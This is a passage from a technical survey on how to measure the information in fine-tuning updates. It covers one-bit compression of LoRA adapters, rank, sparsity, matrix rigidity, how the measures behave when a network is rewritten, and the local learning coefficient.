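The adaptive code divides the bits among the rows to minimize the weight error. It had a smaller error than the uniform code, partly because it deleted rows that contributed little to the error, but this destroyed nearly all of the behavior. When it had to keep every row, it did as well as the uniform code. The code with exact zeros had by far the largest error but kept most of the gain.

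The reason is that the network is more sensitive to some changes than to others. If compression adds a small error e to a well-trained update, the loss in performance is approximately

cost ≈ ½ eᵀHe

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply performance falls as the weights move in each direction. Suppose there are only two weights and this formula comes to ½(100e₁² + e₂²). An error of 0.1 in the first weight costs 0.5, while an error of 0.5 in the second costs 0.125. The second error is five times as large but does a quarter of the damage. Weight error would be a reliable guide only if every direction were equally sensitive.

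David and colleagues also found this difference between layers. For the same total number of bits, reducing precision in the last third of the network did the most damage, even though the updates there were no larger than elsewhere.

### The same data, different base models

The same training data can require very different numbers of bits per value on different base models. Keeping 90% of the gain from mathematics training took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model of the same size. The base model also affects which dataset requires the fewest bits. Of three datasets, one for tagging entries in financial reports required the fewest on six of seven base models, but the mathematics data required fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

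More than H changes across these comparisons. Each rate refers to 90% of that model's own gain, and a model that is already good at mathematics may have different things left to learn. The training data also produce a different update in each model.

The formula explains why direction matters, but it can't predict the damage at most of these rates because it assumes small errors, and coding below one bit per value makes large ones. David and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured damage and found them close above one bit per value but wrong below it, where some predicted damage when performance improved, or the reverse.

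They also looked for a way to predict the rate before training. Their main candidate used the gradients that the training data produce in the base model. Across 24 training conditions on Mistral-7B, its rank correlation with the measured rate was 0.92. In three later tests, two of them on new base models, the correlations were −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1.

### Compression can repair an update

Sometimes the compressed update performs much better than the original. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 mathematics problems in which each question came with the worked reasoning for a different problem, followed by the correct answer to the question itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the same adapter to 0.52 bits per value, accuracy rose to 82.9%, about the same as the 83.2% from training on the correct solutions.

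The result depended heavily on which bits were removed. Keeping only the strongest direction of the damaged update gave 39.6% at 16 bits per number but 81.4% at one bit. At every budget up to 16 (the number of directions times the bits per number), keeping many directions at one bit per number worked better than keeping fewer at higher precision.

One-bit coding improves a harmful update largely because it shrinks it. Suppose we add only a fraction α of the update to the base model. (This α is unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor.) Performance is then approximately

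U(α) ≈ U(0) + aα − ½bα²

where a is how quickly performance improves at first and b is how strongly the curve bends down. The best fraction is a/b, and beyond 2a/b the model is worse than the base model. If a/b is 0.3, using three tenths of the update helps the most, while the full update does harm.

Rescaling the strongest direction at full precision recovered most of the accuracy that one-bit coding had. The one-bit version was still slightly more accurate when both had the same length, so shrinkage isn't the whole explanation. Scaling the entire damaged update down to the length of its strongest direction left accuracy unchanged at 23.9%. But that control may not have shrunk the update much if the strongest direction already accounted for most of its length.

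The harm also varied by direction. David and colleagues tested groups of neighboring directions at full precision. Groups containing the strongest directions generally did harm, groups in the middle helped, and the weakest groups had little effect. But the strongest direction worked very well on its own at one bit, so its harm seems to come mostly from its length.

Training a larger adapter and then compressing it gave higher accuracy than training a small one from the start. When David and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on the scrambled solutions and then coded it at one bit, accuracy was about 60%. Adapters trained at ranks 2 to 16 and compressed to the same final size reached 78% to 81%.

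The repair was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B than on Qwen2.5-7B. With uniform one-bit coding of all 16 directions, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 65.8% on Qwen, from 19.8% to 34.7% on Llama, and from 15.7% to 24.2% on Mistral.

David and colleagues also report that the repaired adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy on harder mathematics, compared with 44% for an adapter trained on correct solutions. Much of this gap probably comes from the answer format, since most of these tests are multiple choice and require a letter within 32 tokens. On high school mathematics, the adapter trained on correct solutions scored 1.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably writing out solutions instead of choosing a letter. On MATH-500, which allows long answers, its accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 49.5%.

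### Predicting the rate by shrinking the update

If compression acts mostly like shrinking an update, the rate should depend on how far the update can shrink before the behavior is lost. David and colleagues turned this into a simple rule.

They first measure how much one-bit coding shortens the update along its original direction:

γ = ⟨Δ₁, Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the original update and Δ₁ is the one-bit version. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, one-bit coding might replace (3, 1) with (2, 2), which keeps the signs and uses the average size. Then γ is (3×2 + 1×2)/(3² + 1²), or 0.8. A LoRA update is the product of B and A, so if coding scales both by 0.8 in this way, the product shrinks to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

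Keeping a fraction p of the directions at one bit then acts roughly like scaling the original update by pγ, and the file takes about p bits per value. If α90 is the smallest scale at which the uncompressed update keeps 90% of its gain, compression should work until pγ falls to α90. This gives

R*(0.9) ≈ α90 / γ

An update that still works at 0.3 of its length and has a γ of 0.6 should need about 0.5 bits per value. Finding α90 takes only five test scales and 64 unseen examples. The rule has no fitted coefficients.

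On 42 adapters from five base models, the rule explained 95% of the variation in the rates, and its typical error was 0.068 bits per value, slightly lower than the best alternative predictor's 0.076. On a broader set of 58 adapters trained on 34 datasets, the rule's error was 0.105, much lower than the best alternative's 0.177.

David and colleagues settled on the rule using six adapters from two other base models, but they had already measured the rates of the 42 and the 58 when they formulated it. They describe the fit as retrospective, and nobody has yet used the rule to predict rates before measuring them.

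### Compressing full weight differences

A LoRA adapter is already a restricted update, but researchers have also compressed ΔW, the full weight difference from training every weight. *BitDelta* (2024) keeps only the sign of each weight's change and one shared magnitude per matrix. This retained most of the fine-tuned models' performance, and after the shared magnitudes were tuned further, scores on GSM8K and a test of truthfulness were within one or two points of the originals. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that performance dropped steeply when the shared magnitude was altered, so the update's magnitude still matters.

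Newer one-bit codes match or beat the original models on some tests. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, used a separate scale for each row or column. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 70.2% on five reasoning and common-sense tests with this code, and 69.3% uncompressed. They don't report the base model's scores, so the tests may mostly measure abilities the base model already had. The compressed file was only 5.2 times smaller than the full model, rather than 16 times, probably because it included parts that the code doesn't compress, such as the word embeddings.

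One bit per weight is not enough for every update. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average weight change grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and one-bit coding and SVD preserved less and less of the performance. The results on GSM8K for a model trained on this kind of data at large scale were:

| Code for the weight difference | Bits per weight | Accuracy | Retained gain |
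|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 5.5% | 0 |
| Signs and one size per matrix | 1 | 39.2% | 0.40 |
| Strongest singular directions | 1 | 44.0% | 0.46 |
| Strongest singular directions | 2 | 69.8% | 0.77 |
| Signs, then the strongest directions of what the signs miss | 2 | 84.8% | 0.95 |
| Full update | 16 | 88.9% | 1 |

The combined code uses one bit per weight for the signs and another for a low-rank correction. Neither part works nearly as well alone, so this update has both a component spread over many directions, which the low-rank correction doesn't capture, and one concentrated in a few directions, which the signs don't capture. A LoRA about the same size as the combined code reached 74.4%. As in the experiments with scrambled solutions, training a larger update and then compressing it worked better than training a small one.

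On a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, compressing the update with a one-bit code worked worse than discarding it. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 64.2% for the base model, 92.3% after fine-tuning and 21.0% with the one-bit code. Li and colleagues' combined code kept accuracy at 91.4%.

Some updates can be compressed much further. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) describes a method that rounds each weight change to 4 bits, deletes at least 95% of the changes at random, and scales up the rest. For three 7-billion-parameter models, it reports 80-fold compression, to 0.2 bits per weight, with an average score of 45.6, compared with 45.4 for the full updates. The mathematics model lost 2.8 points, while the other two improved. For the much smaller T5-base, the paper reports 800-fold compression with no loss in average score.

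These ratios include the surviving values but not their positions. Listing which 5% of the weights survived would take another 0.29 bits per weight, more than the values take. Because the deletions are random, a shared random seed could replace this list.

Training can also impose the one-bit limit from the start, as *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) did with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its better version averaged 66.7% over six tests, compared with 63.7% for a 16-bit adapter. The biggest difference was on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The original model scored 54.3%, the one-bit adapter 52.7% and the 16-bit adapter 43.3%. Much of the one-bit adapter's advantage therefore comes from losing less of the original model's ability to follow instructions. The one-bit adapter fit the training data less closely, and on Llama-2 models it averaged slightly below the 16-bit version.

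Preserving the exact weights takes much more storage than preserving behavior. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) compressed 1,742 language models so that every bit could be recovered. Even after removing duplicate matrices, they cut total storage by only 49.5%.

### Information or surplus length?

A low behavioral rate could mean that an update contains little information, or that training made the update longer than necessary. The rule α90/γ depends on behavior only through α90, since γ comes from the weights alone. If the rule is right, the rate mostly measures how much an update can shrink.

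David and colleagues tested the link to information directly with artificial data. They taught models to assign one of 16 labels to each of 128 items and varied how many of the labels were independent random choices. Each random choice contains 4 bits, so the total ranged from 4 to 512 bits. The behavioral rates didn't follow this order. The absolute sizes are also far too large to be estimates of the minimum. At 0.41 bits per value, the mathematics adapter for Qwen2.5-7B takes about 2 megabytes, while the work on task complexity found that programs of under a kilobyte were enough for large gains on the same test.

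Other evidence points to surplus length. Taking 16 times as many training steps on the same examples barely changed the gain but lowered the behavioral rate. The extra steps may simply have made the update longer. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate tenfold made the updates of image classifiers five to seven times as long. Shrinking a long update to the typical length of the others sometimes made the model more accurate, but in other cases the model needed a little more training to recover. In language models, *Task Vector Descent* (2026) found that using only part of an update helped most after long training on one kind of data.

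But an update's length is not always surplus. David and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed and found that the rate rose as they increased the number of different examples from 2,000 to 32,000. It also tended to rise when they kept the number of examples at 8,000 but drew them from a wider variety of problems. In these experiments, the rate behaved like a measure of how much there was to learn. Li and colleagues' updates also grew longer with more data, but they became harder to compress. If the added length had been pure surplus, one-bit coding should have worked at least as well as before.

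One-bit coding shortens an update and adds an error at right angles to it, which may explain the conflict. For normally distributed weight changes and the best single size shared by all of them, the coded update contains 64% of the original, plus an error about 48% as long as the original. Shortening is harmless, or even helpful, if the update was too long. But the error grows with the update, and by the quadratic formula, doubling the error's length quadruples the harm it does. The LoRA results fit a rule that ignores this error, while in Li and colleagues' large updates the error probably dominates.

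Behavioral rates are most informative when the base model, codec, learning rate and number of steps are the same. Otherwise, a behavior could get a lower rate just because it was trained for longer.

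## Why do the measures disagree about the same edit?

The measures can disagree about a single matrix even when no training is involved. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. If an edit adds a 16-bit number to each entry, listing all the numbers takes 268 million bits, or about 34 megabytes, but many edits have much shorter descriptions.

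### Five edits to one matrix

A single-entry edit changes one number in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The matrix has 2^24 entries, so specifying the position takes 24 bits. Specifying the value takes another 16, for a total of 40 bits.

A diagonal edit changes the 4,096 entries on the line from the top left corner of a weight matrix to the bottom right, each by an unrelated amount. The values take 8 kilobytes to store. The positions take almost no space, because the word "diagonal" specifies all of them.

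A rank-1 edit adds uᵢvⱼ to the entry in row i and column j of a weight matrix, where u and v are lists of 4,096 unrelated numbers each. The lists take 16 kilobytes to store, but the edit changes nearly every entry in the matrix.

Seeded noise adds a random number to every entry. A recipient with the same random number generator can reproduce the noise from 48 bits, made up of a 32-bit seed and a 16-bit noise scale.

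The last edit is the rank-1 edit plus independent noise whose squared norm is 1% of the rank-1 edit's. We assume this noise does not affect the behavior.

| Edit | Entries changed | Exact rank | Sufficient rank | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 1 (0.000006%) | 1 | 1 | 40 bits |
| Diagonal | 4,096 (0.024%) | 4,096 | Up to 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| Rank-1 | Nearly all | 1 | 1 | 16 kilobytes |
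| Seeded noise | Nearly all | 4,096 | Up to 4,096 | 48 bits |
| Rank-1 plus faint noise | Nearly all | 4,096 | 1 | 16 kilobytes for the behavior, up to 34 megabytes for the exact matrix |

The lengths leave out about 3 bits for telling the recipient which of the five recipes to follow. They also assume that the numbers have no pattern. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry is also a full-rank edit, but it takes only 16 bits to describe. Few diagonal edits are that simple, by the same counting argument as for random cipher keys.

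The diagonal edit changes about 4,096 times fewer entries than the rank-1 edit, but its rank is 4,096 times higher. Their description lengths differ only by a factor of two, because the diagonal edit has 4,096 free numbers and the rank-1 edit has 8,192. Counting entries overstates the size of an edit like the rank-1 edit, whose entries are determined by a few shared numbers, while rank overstates the size of an edit like the diagonal one, which has many directions but only one free number in each.

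The rank-1 edit and the seeded noise change about the same number of entries. The noise has 4,096 times the rank, but its description is about 2,700 times shorter because a short program generates all of its directions. No test of the matrix could easily detect a relation among those directions. The noise takes almost as few bits to describe as the single-entry edit, although it changes 16.8 million entries instead of one.

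Adding faint noise to the rank-1 edit raises its exact rank from 1 to 4,096 without changing the behavior. Its numerical rank, which counts only singular values above a threshold, rises to about 3,300 under the usual threshold of about 0.0005 of the largest singular value. Stronger noise would bring the numerical rank close to the 99% or more of full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after RL.

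### Why intrinsic dimension is not in the table

Any single edit lies on a line, so each of the five edits would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 if the experimenter could choose that line. When the subspaces are chosen in advance, the intrinsic dimension depends on which other edits would also have worked.

The same single-entry edit can have an intrinsic dimension of 1 or 16,777,216, depending on whether the other entries are free to change. Suppose a behavior requires one particular entry to rise by exactly 1. If the other entries don't matter, the weights that produce the behavior only have to satisfy one equation, and a random line through the base model will almost certainly cross them. If the other entries must keep their exact values, the single-entry edit is the only solution, and a random subspace will miss that solution unless the subspace has all 16,777,216 dimensions.

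The choice of subspace family matters as much. In the version where the other entries don't matter, training along one random line is enough. If the experimenter instead trains a random subset of the entries, the subset has to include the right entry, and a 50% chance of including it requires 8.4 million trainable entries.

### Bounds that work in one direction

If an edit is sparse, low-rank or low-dimensional, we can use that structure to describe it, so each of these measures gives an upper bound on the edit's description length. Let L be the description length and b the number of bits per stored value.

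For an edit that changes k of N entries:

L ≤ log2 C(N, k) + kb

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of N, so the first term is the information needed to specify the positions.

For an edit of rank r to a matrix with m rows and n columns:

L ≤ r(m + n)b

For an edit with d coordinates in the subspace given by a matrix P:

L ≤ db + L(P)

L(P) is the number of bits needed to describe the subspace. All three formulas leave out the small, fixed number of bits needed for the decoding instructions and for stating k, r or d. The last two apply only if storing each number in b bits preserves the behavior.

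Recording which entries changed can take about as much space as recording their new values. For 4,096 arbitrary positions in this matrix, the positions take about 7 kilobytes and the values take 8. If 20% of the entries change, as in many RL updates, the positions take 0.72 bits per entry of the whole matrix and the values take 3.2. The total of 3.9 bits is about a quarter of the 16 bits per entry needed to list everything. If every changed weight had moved to one of its two neighboring stored values, one bit would be enough to record each new value, and this bound would fall to 0.92 bits per entry.

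The low-rank bound is shorter than the full list only for ranks below 2,048, half of the maximum. The third bound depends heavily on P, which takes a few dozen bits to describe if a seed generates it and far more if it comes from earlier training.

An edit that takes few bits to describe can still be large by the other measures, so the bounds don't hold in reverse. Seeded noise, for example, takes 48 bits to describe but changes nearly every entry and has full rank. If a behavior required exactly those weights, it would also have the largest possible intrinsic dimension.

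Iofinova and Alistarh found something similar in a trained model. They fine-tuned their small model to give the same answer to one type of question about any of 120,000 subjects. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and they point out that the model could have kept its stored facts and learned only to output that answer. But LoRA at rank 128 and full-rank training worked best of the ranks they tried, and accuracy on the remaining facts fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. Training may well have made a much larger edit than the rule required.

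The bounds also imply that an edit with very few free numbers cannot produce a behavior that needs many bits. The random letter cipher has about 2^88 possible keys. Five 16-bit coordinates in a fixed subspace allow at most 2^80 different edits, so they can cover fewer than one key in 300. A typical key therefore needs at least six coordinates, whatever the training method. This argument depends on the key being random, so it gives no lower bound for a skill such as mathematics, which the base model may already mostly contain.

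### Matrix rigidity

Sparsity limits rank only when an edit is extremely sparse. Midrijānis points out in *Three lines proof of the lower bound for the matrix rigidity* that changing one entry of a matrix changes its rank by at most 1. An edit that changes k entries therefore has rank at most k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this bound stops restricting the rank once 4,096 entries (0.024%) have changed. RL with SGD can come close to that level, but an RL update that changes 20% of the entries changes about 800 times as many.

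If the changed entries have random positions and unrelated values, an n × n update matrix almost certainly has full rank once slightly more than (ln n)/n of its entries are nonzero, which is about 0.2% for n = 4,096. At that density, every row and column is likely to contain at least one change. In a 20% update, each row has about 800 changed entries, so full rank is not surprising. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast RL's sparse but full-rank updates with LoRA's low-rank updates. The difference is real, but an update can have high rank without any special selection of weights.

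A harder question is how many entries of a full-rank matrix would have to change to make its rank low. This number is called *matrix rigidity*. As Ramya (2020), in *Recent Progress on Matrix Rigidity*, recounts, Leslie Valiant introduced it to study how many steps certain computations need, and Dima Grigoriev studied it independently. The rigidity of a matrix A for rank r is

R(A, r) = the smallest number of entries to change so that the rank is at most r

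For a diagonal edit with no zeros on its diagonal, R is n − r, because setting one diagonal entry to zero lowers the rank by one. For any n×n matrix, (n − r)² changes are enough to reduce the rank to r. One can keep r independent rows and r suitable columns, then adjust the remaining (n − r)×(n − r) block until every row is a combination of the kept rows.

Almost every matrix of real numbers needs all (n − r)² changes. A matrix of rank r has 2nr − r² free numbers, and changing s entries adds s more. Covering all n² dimensions of the space of matrices therefore takes

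s ≥ n² − 2nr + r² = (n − r)²

Ramya gives a related result for finite number systems, in which most matrices also come close to this limit.

The diagonal edit and typical random noise both have rank 4,096, but their rigidities differ greatly. Reducing the rank to 1 takes 4,095 changed entries for the diagonal edit and 16.8 million, or 99.95% of the matrix, for the noise. Halving the rank takes 2,048 changes for the diagonal edit and 4.2 million for the noise. A full-rank matrix can therefore need almost any number of changed entries to reach low rank.

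A matrix can also be rigid despite having a short description. The Walsh–Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, and a simple formula gives every entry. Alman (2026), in *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform*, proved that changing up to 1% of its entries can't reduce its rank to (log2 N)²/80 or below, where N is its width. The proof covers widths of at least 2^2000 and arithmetic with only three numbers, so it doesn't apply to the matrices in language models. But it does show that an edit can have a short formula and still not be the sum of a sparse edit and a low-rank edit within those limits. Random matrices are rigid with high probability, but it is much harder to prove that a particular matrix given by a formula is rigid.

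Splitting an update into a sparse part and a low-rank part may not settle the disagreement, because the split can be ambiguous. *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion* (Tanner, Thompson and Vary, 2018) gives the example of a matrix with two nonzero entries in different rows and columns. It could be two changed entries, two rank-1 pieces, or one of each. The usual way to avoid this ambiguity is to require the directions of the low-rank part to be spread over many rows and columns.

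The best split into a low-rank matrix and a sparse one may not exist. The matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) can't be written as a rank-1 matrix plus one changed entry, but Tanner and colleagues show that such a sum can come as close to it as we like if the two parts are large enough. In their construction, getting within 0.01 of every entry takes a rank-1 matrix with an entry of 100 and a sparse correction of −100. *Using Elimination Theory to construct Rigid Matrices* (2009) gives a 3×3 matrix that needs four changed entries to reach rank 1, although some matrices arbitrarily close to it need only three. Allowing any error, however small, can therefore change these counts.

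### Four causes of disagreement

Some measures disagree because they describe different things: the update that training produced, the smallest update that would work, or the whole set of weights that work. If a measure changes a lot when a different method trains the same behavior, as the number of changed weights did when SGD replaced Adam, it mostly describes the training run. The smallest sufficient rank also depends on how much of the network is trained. For some of their edits, Iofinova and Alistarh found that training a single block was enough at LoRA rank 64, but at rank 32 they generally had to train several.

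Other disagreements come from the *basis*, the set of axes used to describe the edit. Counting changed weights uses one axis per weight. Rank uses the input and output directions that best fit the matrix, and a random subspace isn't aligned with any particular axes. With the right axes, the rank-1 edit in the table would change only a single entry, so nearly all of its 16 kilobytes store its two directions.

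The third cause is that measures handle precision and noise differently. A measure may count every difference, ignore those below a threshold, or ignore any that don't affect the behavior. Researchers can check how much of a result depends on this choice by repeating the measurement with several tolerances, or in several number formats as Hu, Zhao and colleagues did.

The fourth cause is shared information, which the recipient has before the message arrives and which may include the base model, the decoder, a random number generator and the subspace. It is sensible to leave this information out of the count, as David and colleagues do with the base model, but doing so can change the result enormously. If the recipient didn't have the generator, the 48-bit noise edit could take 34 megabytes, unless the message included the generator's code.

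Most of the conflicts in the experiments have one or two of these causes:

| Conflict | Main cause |
|---|---|
| One model's update sparsity is 96% at a loose tolerance and 72% at a strict one | Precision and noise |
| RL changes few weights, but its updates have nearly full rank | Basis |
| An RL update has nearly full rank, but one stretched direction per matrix gives most of the gain | Precision and noise; different objects |
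| Adam changes about 9% of the weights and SGD less than 0.02%, with similar scores | Different objects |
| Nearly separate random sets of weights can all produce the behavior | Different objects |
| Full fine-tuning gives an effective rank above 400, but LoRA does almost as well at rank 1 | Different objects |
| TinyLoRA trains 13 numbers but can change billions of weights | Basis; shared information |
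| A 12-bit seed code gives a full-rank edit to nearly every weight | Shared information |
| A strong mathematics score takes less than a kilobyte after post-training but hundreds of kilobytes before | Shared information |
| A compressed mathematics adapter takes 2 megabytes, but programs under a kilobyte give large gains | Different objects |
| Exact compression halves the storage for a collection of models, but one bit per weight often preserves behavior | Precision and noise |

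The measures disagree about the single stretched direction for two reasons. Sufficient rank ignores weak directions that numerical rank counts, so the two measures treat noise differently. Stretching the direction also creates a different update from the one training produced.

The compressed mathematics adapter is larger than the short programs because its codec can only shorten or coarsen an update that training has already produced, while a program doesn't have to resemble the adapter. The two sizes were also measured with different tests and base models, so their exact ratio means little.

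Some conflicts come from how the behavior is defined rather than from the measures. The two thresholds for TinyLoRA, 90% of the full score and 90% of the gain, define different behaviors, and the stricter one requires more coordinates.

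## Which measures survive when the same network is written differently?

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same behaviors, so a measure of the capacity those behaviors use should not depend on which network we examine. To test a measure, we rewrite the base model and the fine-tuned model in the same way, without changing what either one computes, and measure the update again. If the result changes, it depended partly on how the weights were written.

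### Five ways to rewrite a network

The simplest rewriting changes the order of the neurons. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes

3 × ReLU(2x) + 5 × ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Listing the neurons in the opposite order moves every weight to a new place, but the sum stays the same.

The second rewriting rescales the weights on either side of a ReLU neuron. ReLU(20x) is ten times ReLU(2x), so 0.3 × ReLU(20x) equals 3 × ReLU(2x). If fine-tuning raises the incoming weight from 2 to 2.1 in the original network, the equivalent change in the rescaled network is from 20 to 21, which is ten times as large.

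The third applies where one matrix feeds another with no ReLU or similar step in between. We can rotate the list of numbers that passes between them, as long as the second matrix rotates it back. Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to one weight that feeds the first of two hidden numbers. After a 45-degree rotation, the same edit changes two weights by about 0.07 each.

LoRA allows a fourth rewriting, because BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible r×r matrix G. At rank 1, for example, doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096×4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, but the choice of G accounts for 256 of them, so the update has 130,816 free numbers.

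The last rewriting replaces one weight with the product of two weights. A weight of 6 could become 2 × 3 or 1.5 × 4. The network then has one more trainable number but can't compute anything new.

### How the measures do

The table assumes exact arithmetic. The last two rows are measures based on volume, which come later in this section.

| Measure | Reorder neurons | Rescale ReLU layers | Rotate a basis | Refactor BA | Split a weight |
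|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update sparsity | Same | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Exact rank of ΔW | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Effective rank and sufficient rank | Same | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Intrinsic dimension, random subspace | Same | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Description length | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
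| Behavioral rate with a fixed codec | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Local learning coefficient | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, except near zero |
| Local volume | Same | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |

Update sparsity is not preserved under rotation, because rotation spreads a change to one weight over many. With rounding, it is not preserved under rescaling either, because a change below a fixed tolerance in one version of the network can exceed it in another.

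Rotation preserves the singular values of ΔW, so it preserves every kind of rank. Rescaling stretches some rows or columns more than others. It keeps the number of independent directions the same but can make a weak direction strong, which changes the effective rank and the order in which we keep directions when we look for the sufficient rank.

Description length survives rewriting best, because a recipient who has the rewritten base model can undo the rewriting and then follow the original instructions. The message grows by at most the length of the instructions for undoing it, which is a few dozen bits if a seed generated the rotation. This bound holds only for the shortest possible message. A practical codec such as one-bit rounding depends on the individual numbers in B and A, so its result can change with G unless it first puts the two matrices into a standard form.

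In a stricter version of the test, we rewrite only the fine-tuned model. If we reorder its neurons and then subtract the base weights, nearly every weight in the affected matrices seems to have changed, although the behavior is the same. Every measure computed directly from ΔW fails this version. These measures make sense only because fine-tuning starts from the base model and usually moves the weights a short distance, so each neuron stays in the same position.

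### Rotating a layer before training

Zhu and colleagues used rewritings of this kind to study why separate RL runs change many of the same weights. They changed two attention layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, which move information between tokens. In layer 25, they rotated the space between the value matrix, which prepares the information, and the output matrix, which passes it on. In layer 20, they did the same and also reordered the attention heads, which work in parallel. They proved that neither step changes what the network computes.

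Zhu and colleagues then trained the rewritten model with RL and compared the locations of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the others. They interpret this as causal evidence that the base model influences where the updates occur.

However, the overlap would have fallen even if both runs had learned the same thing. Under plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic, the gradient rotates along with the weights, so the rewritten network would compute the same function as the original at every step, but the changes would fall on different individual weights. Testing whether the learning itself had changed would require rotating the update back before comparing it. Without that step, the experiment mainly shows that the shared locations depend on the coordinates in which the network is written.

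### Measuring the room around a solution

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much room a trained network's weights have to vary, and it does not use the update. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same result.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss (prediction error) is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, this volume usually shrinks like a power of ε:

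V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights twice as close to the best solution.

Three losses with only two weights, a and b, show how this works.

For the loss a² + b², the weights with a loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

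The loss (ab − 1)² puts only one constraint on the two weights, ab = 1. Every point on the curve b = 1/a is therefore a perfect solution, and the weights with a loss of at most ε form a thin band around the curve. The band is 2√ε/a wide at each value of a. For a between ½ and 2, its total area is about 2.8√ε, so λ = ½.

For (ab)², the solutions are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. If a and b are both between −1 and 1, the area is

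4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The exponent is again ½, but the logarithm makes the volume shrink slightly more slowly. A second number, the *multiplicity* m, records this. It is 2 here and 1 for the other two losses.

At ε = 0.0001, the three areas are about 0.0003, 0.028 and 0.22.

The same reasoning works with many weights. Suppose the loss rises quadratically in k directions and stays constant in all the others. The weights can then move a distance of about √ε in each of the k directions, so the volume is proportional to (√ε)^k, or ε^(k/2). This gives

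λ = k/2

So λ is half the number of constraints, however many weights the network has. For example, a billion-weight network with 200 constraints has λ = 100. These are the same constraints used in the dimension-counting argument for random subspaces.

### Does the LLC pass the test?

Rewriting a network can make a solution look sharper without changing λ. At a = b = 1, the greatest curvature of (ab − 1)² is 4. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, which give the same product, it is about 200. Curvature-based measures of flatness therefore depend on how the network is written, while λ is ½ at both points.

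Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, proved that the LLC stays the same under a broad class of rewritings, including ones that remove redundant weights. They used this result to calculate the LLC for small networks whose neurons square their input. A neuron with d incoming and p outgoing weights typically adds d + p − 1 constraints, one fewer than its number of weights, because its incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled together without changing the function.

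The proof requires the derivative of the rewriting to have full rank, and splitting a weight into a product can violate this condition. If w = uv and both u and v are zero, small changes in u and v have no first-order effect on w.

This can change λ. Take two weights with the loss w₁² + w₂², so that λ = 1, and write them as w₁ = uv₁ and w₂ = uv₂. The loss becomes

u²(v₁² + v₂²)

If u = 1 and both v's are zero, both v's have to stay near zero to keep the loss low, and λ = 1. If u = 0 and v₁ = 1, only u has to stay near zero, and λ = ½. Both settings give w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the network computes the same function in each, but the LLCs differ.

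This is a small version of LoRA at the start of training, when B is zero and A is not. The LLC stays the same under reversible rewritings, but it can differ between two networks that compute the same function. One remedy is to take the smallest LLC over all the weights that compute that function.

### From volume to description length

Weights that can vary a lot need fewer digits, which connects the LLC to compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a result about *two-part codes*. The sender first describes a setting of the network's weights and then sends n data points, compressed with that network's predictions. They showed that a code of this kind exists whose message is longer than the best possible one, which uses the true probabilities of the data, by

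λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The first term comes from a tradeoff over how precisely to describe the weights. Describing them to within an error of ε takes about −log V(ε) bits, so the first part gets longer as ε shrinks, while the error adds about nε to the second part. The total is shortest when ε is about 1/n, and the weights then take about λ log n bits.

With λ = 100 and a million data points, λ log n is about 2,000 bits. If none of a billion weights were redundant, it would be about 10 billion bits. The bounded term could be large at any realistic n, so λ log n isn't an estimate of file size. The proof assumes independent data points and a network that can represent the true probabilities exactly.

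Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and have public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer rounding. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation.

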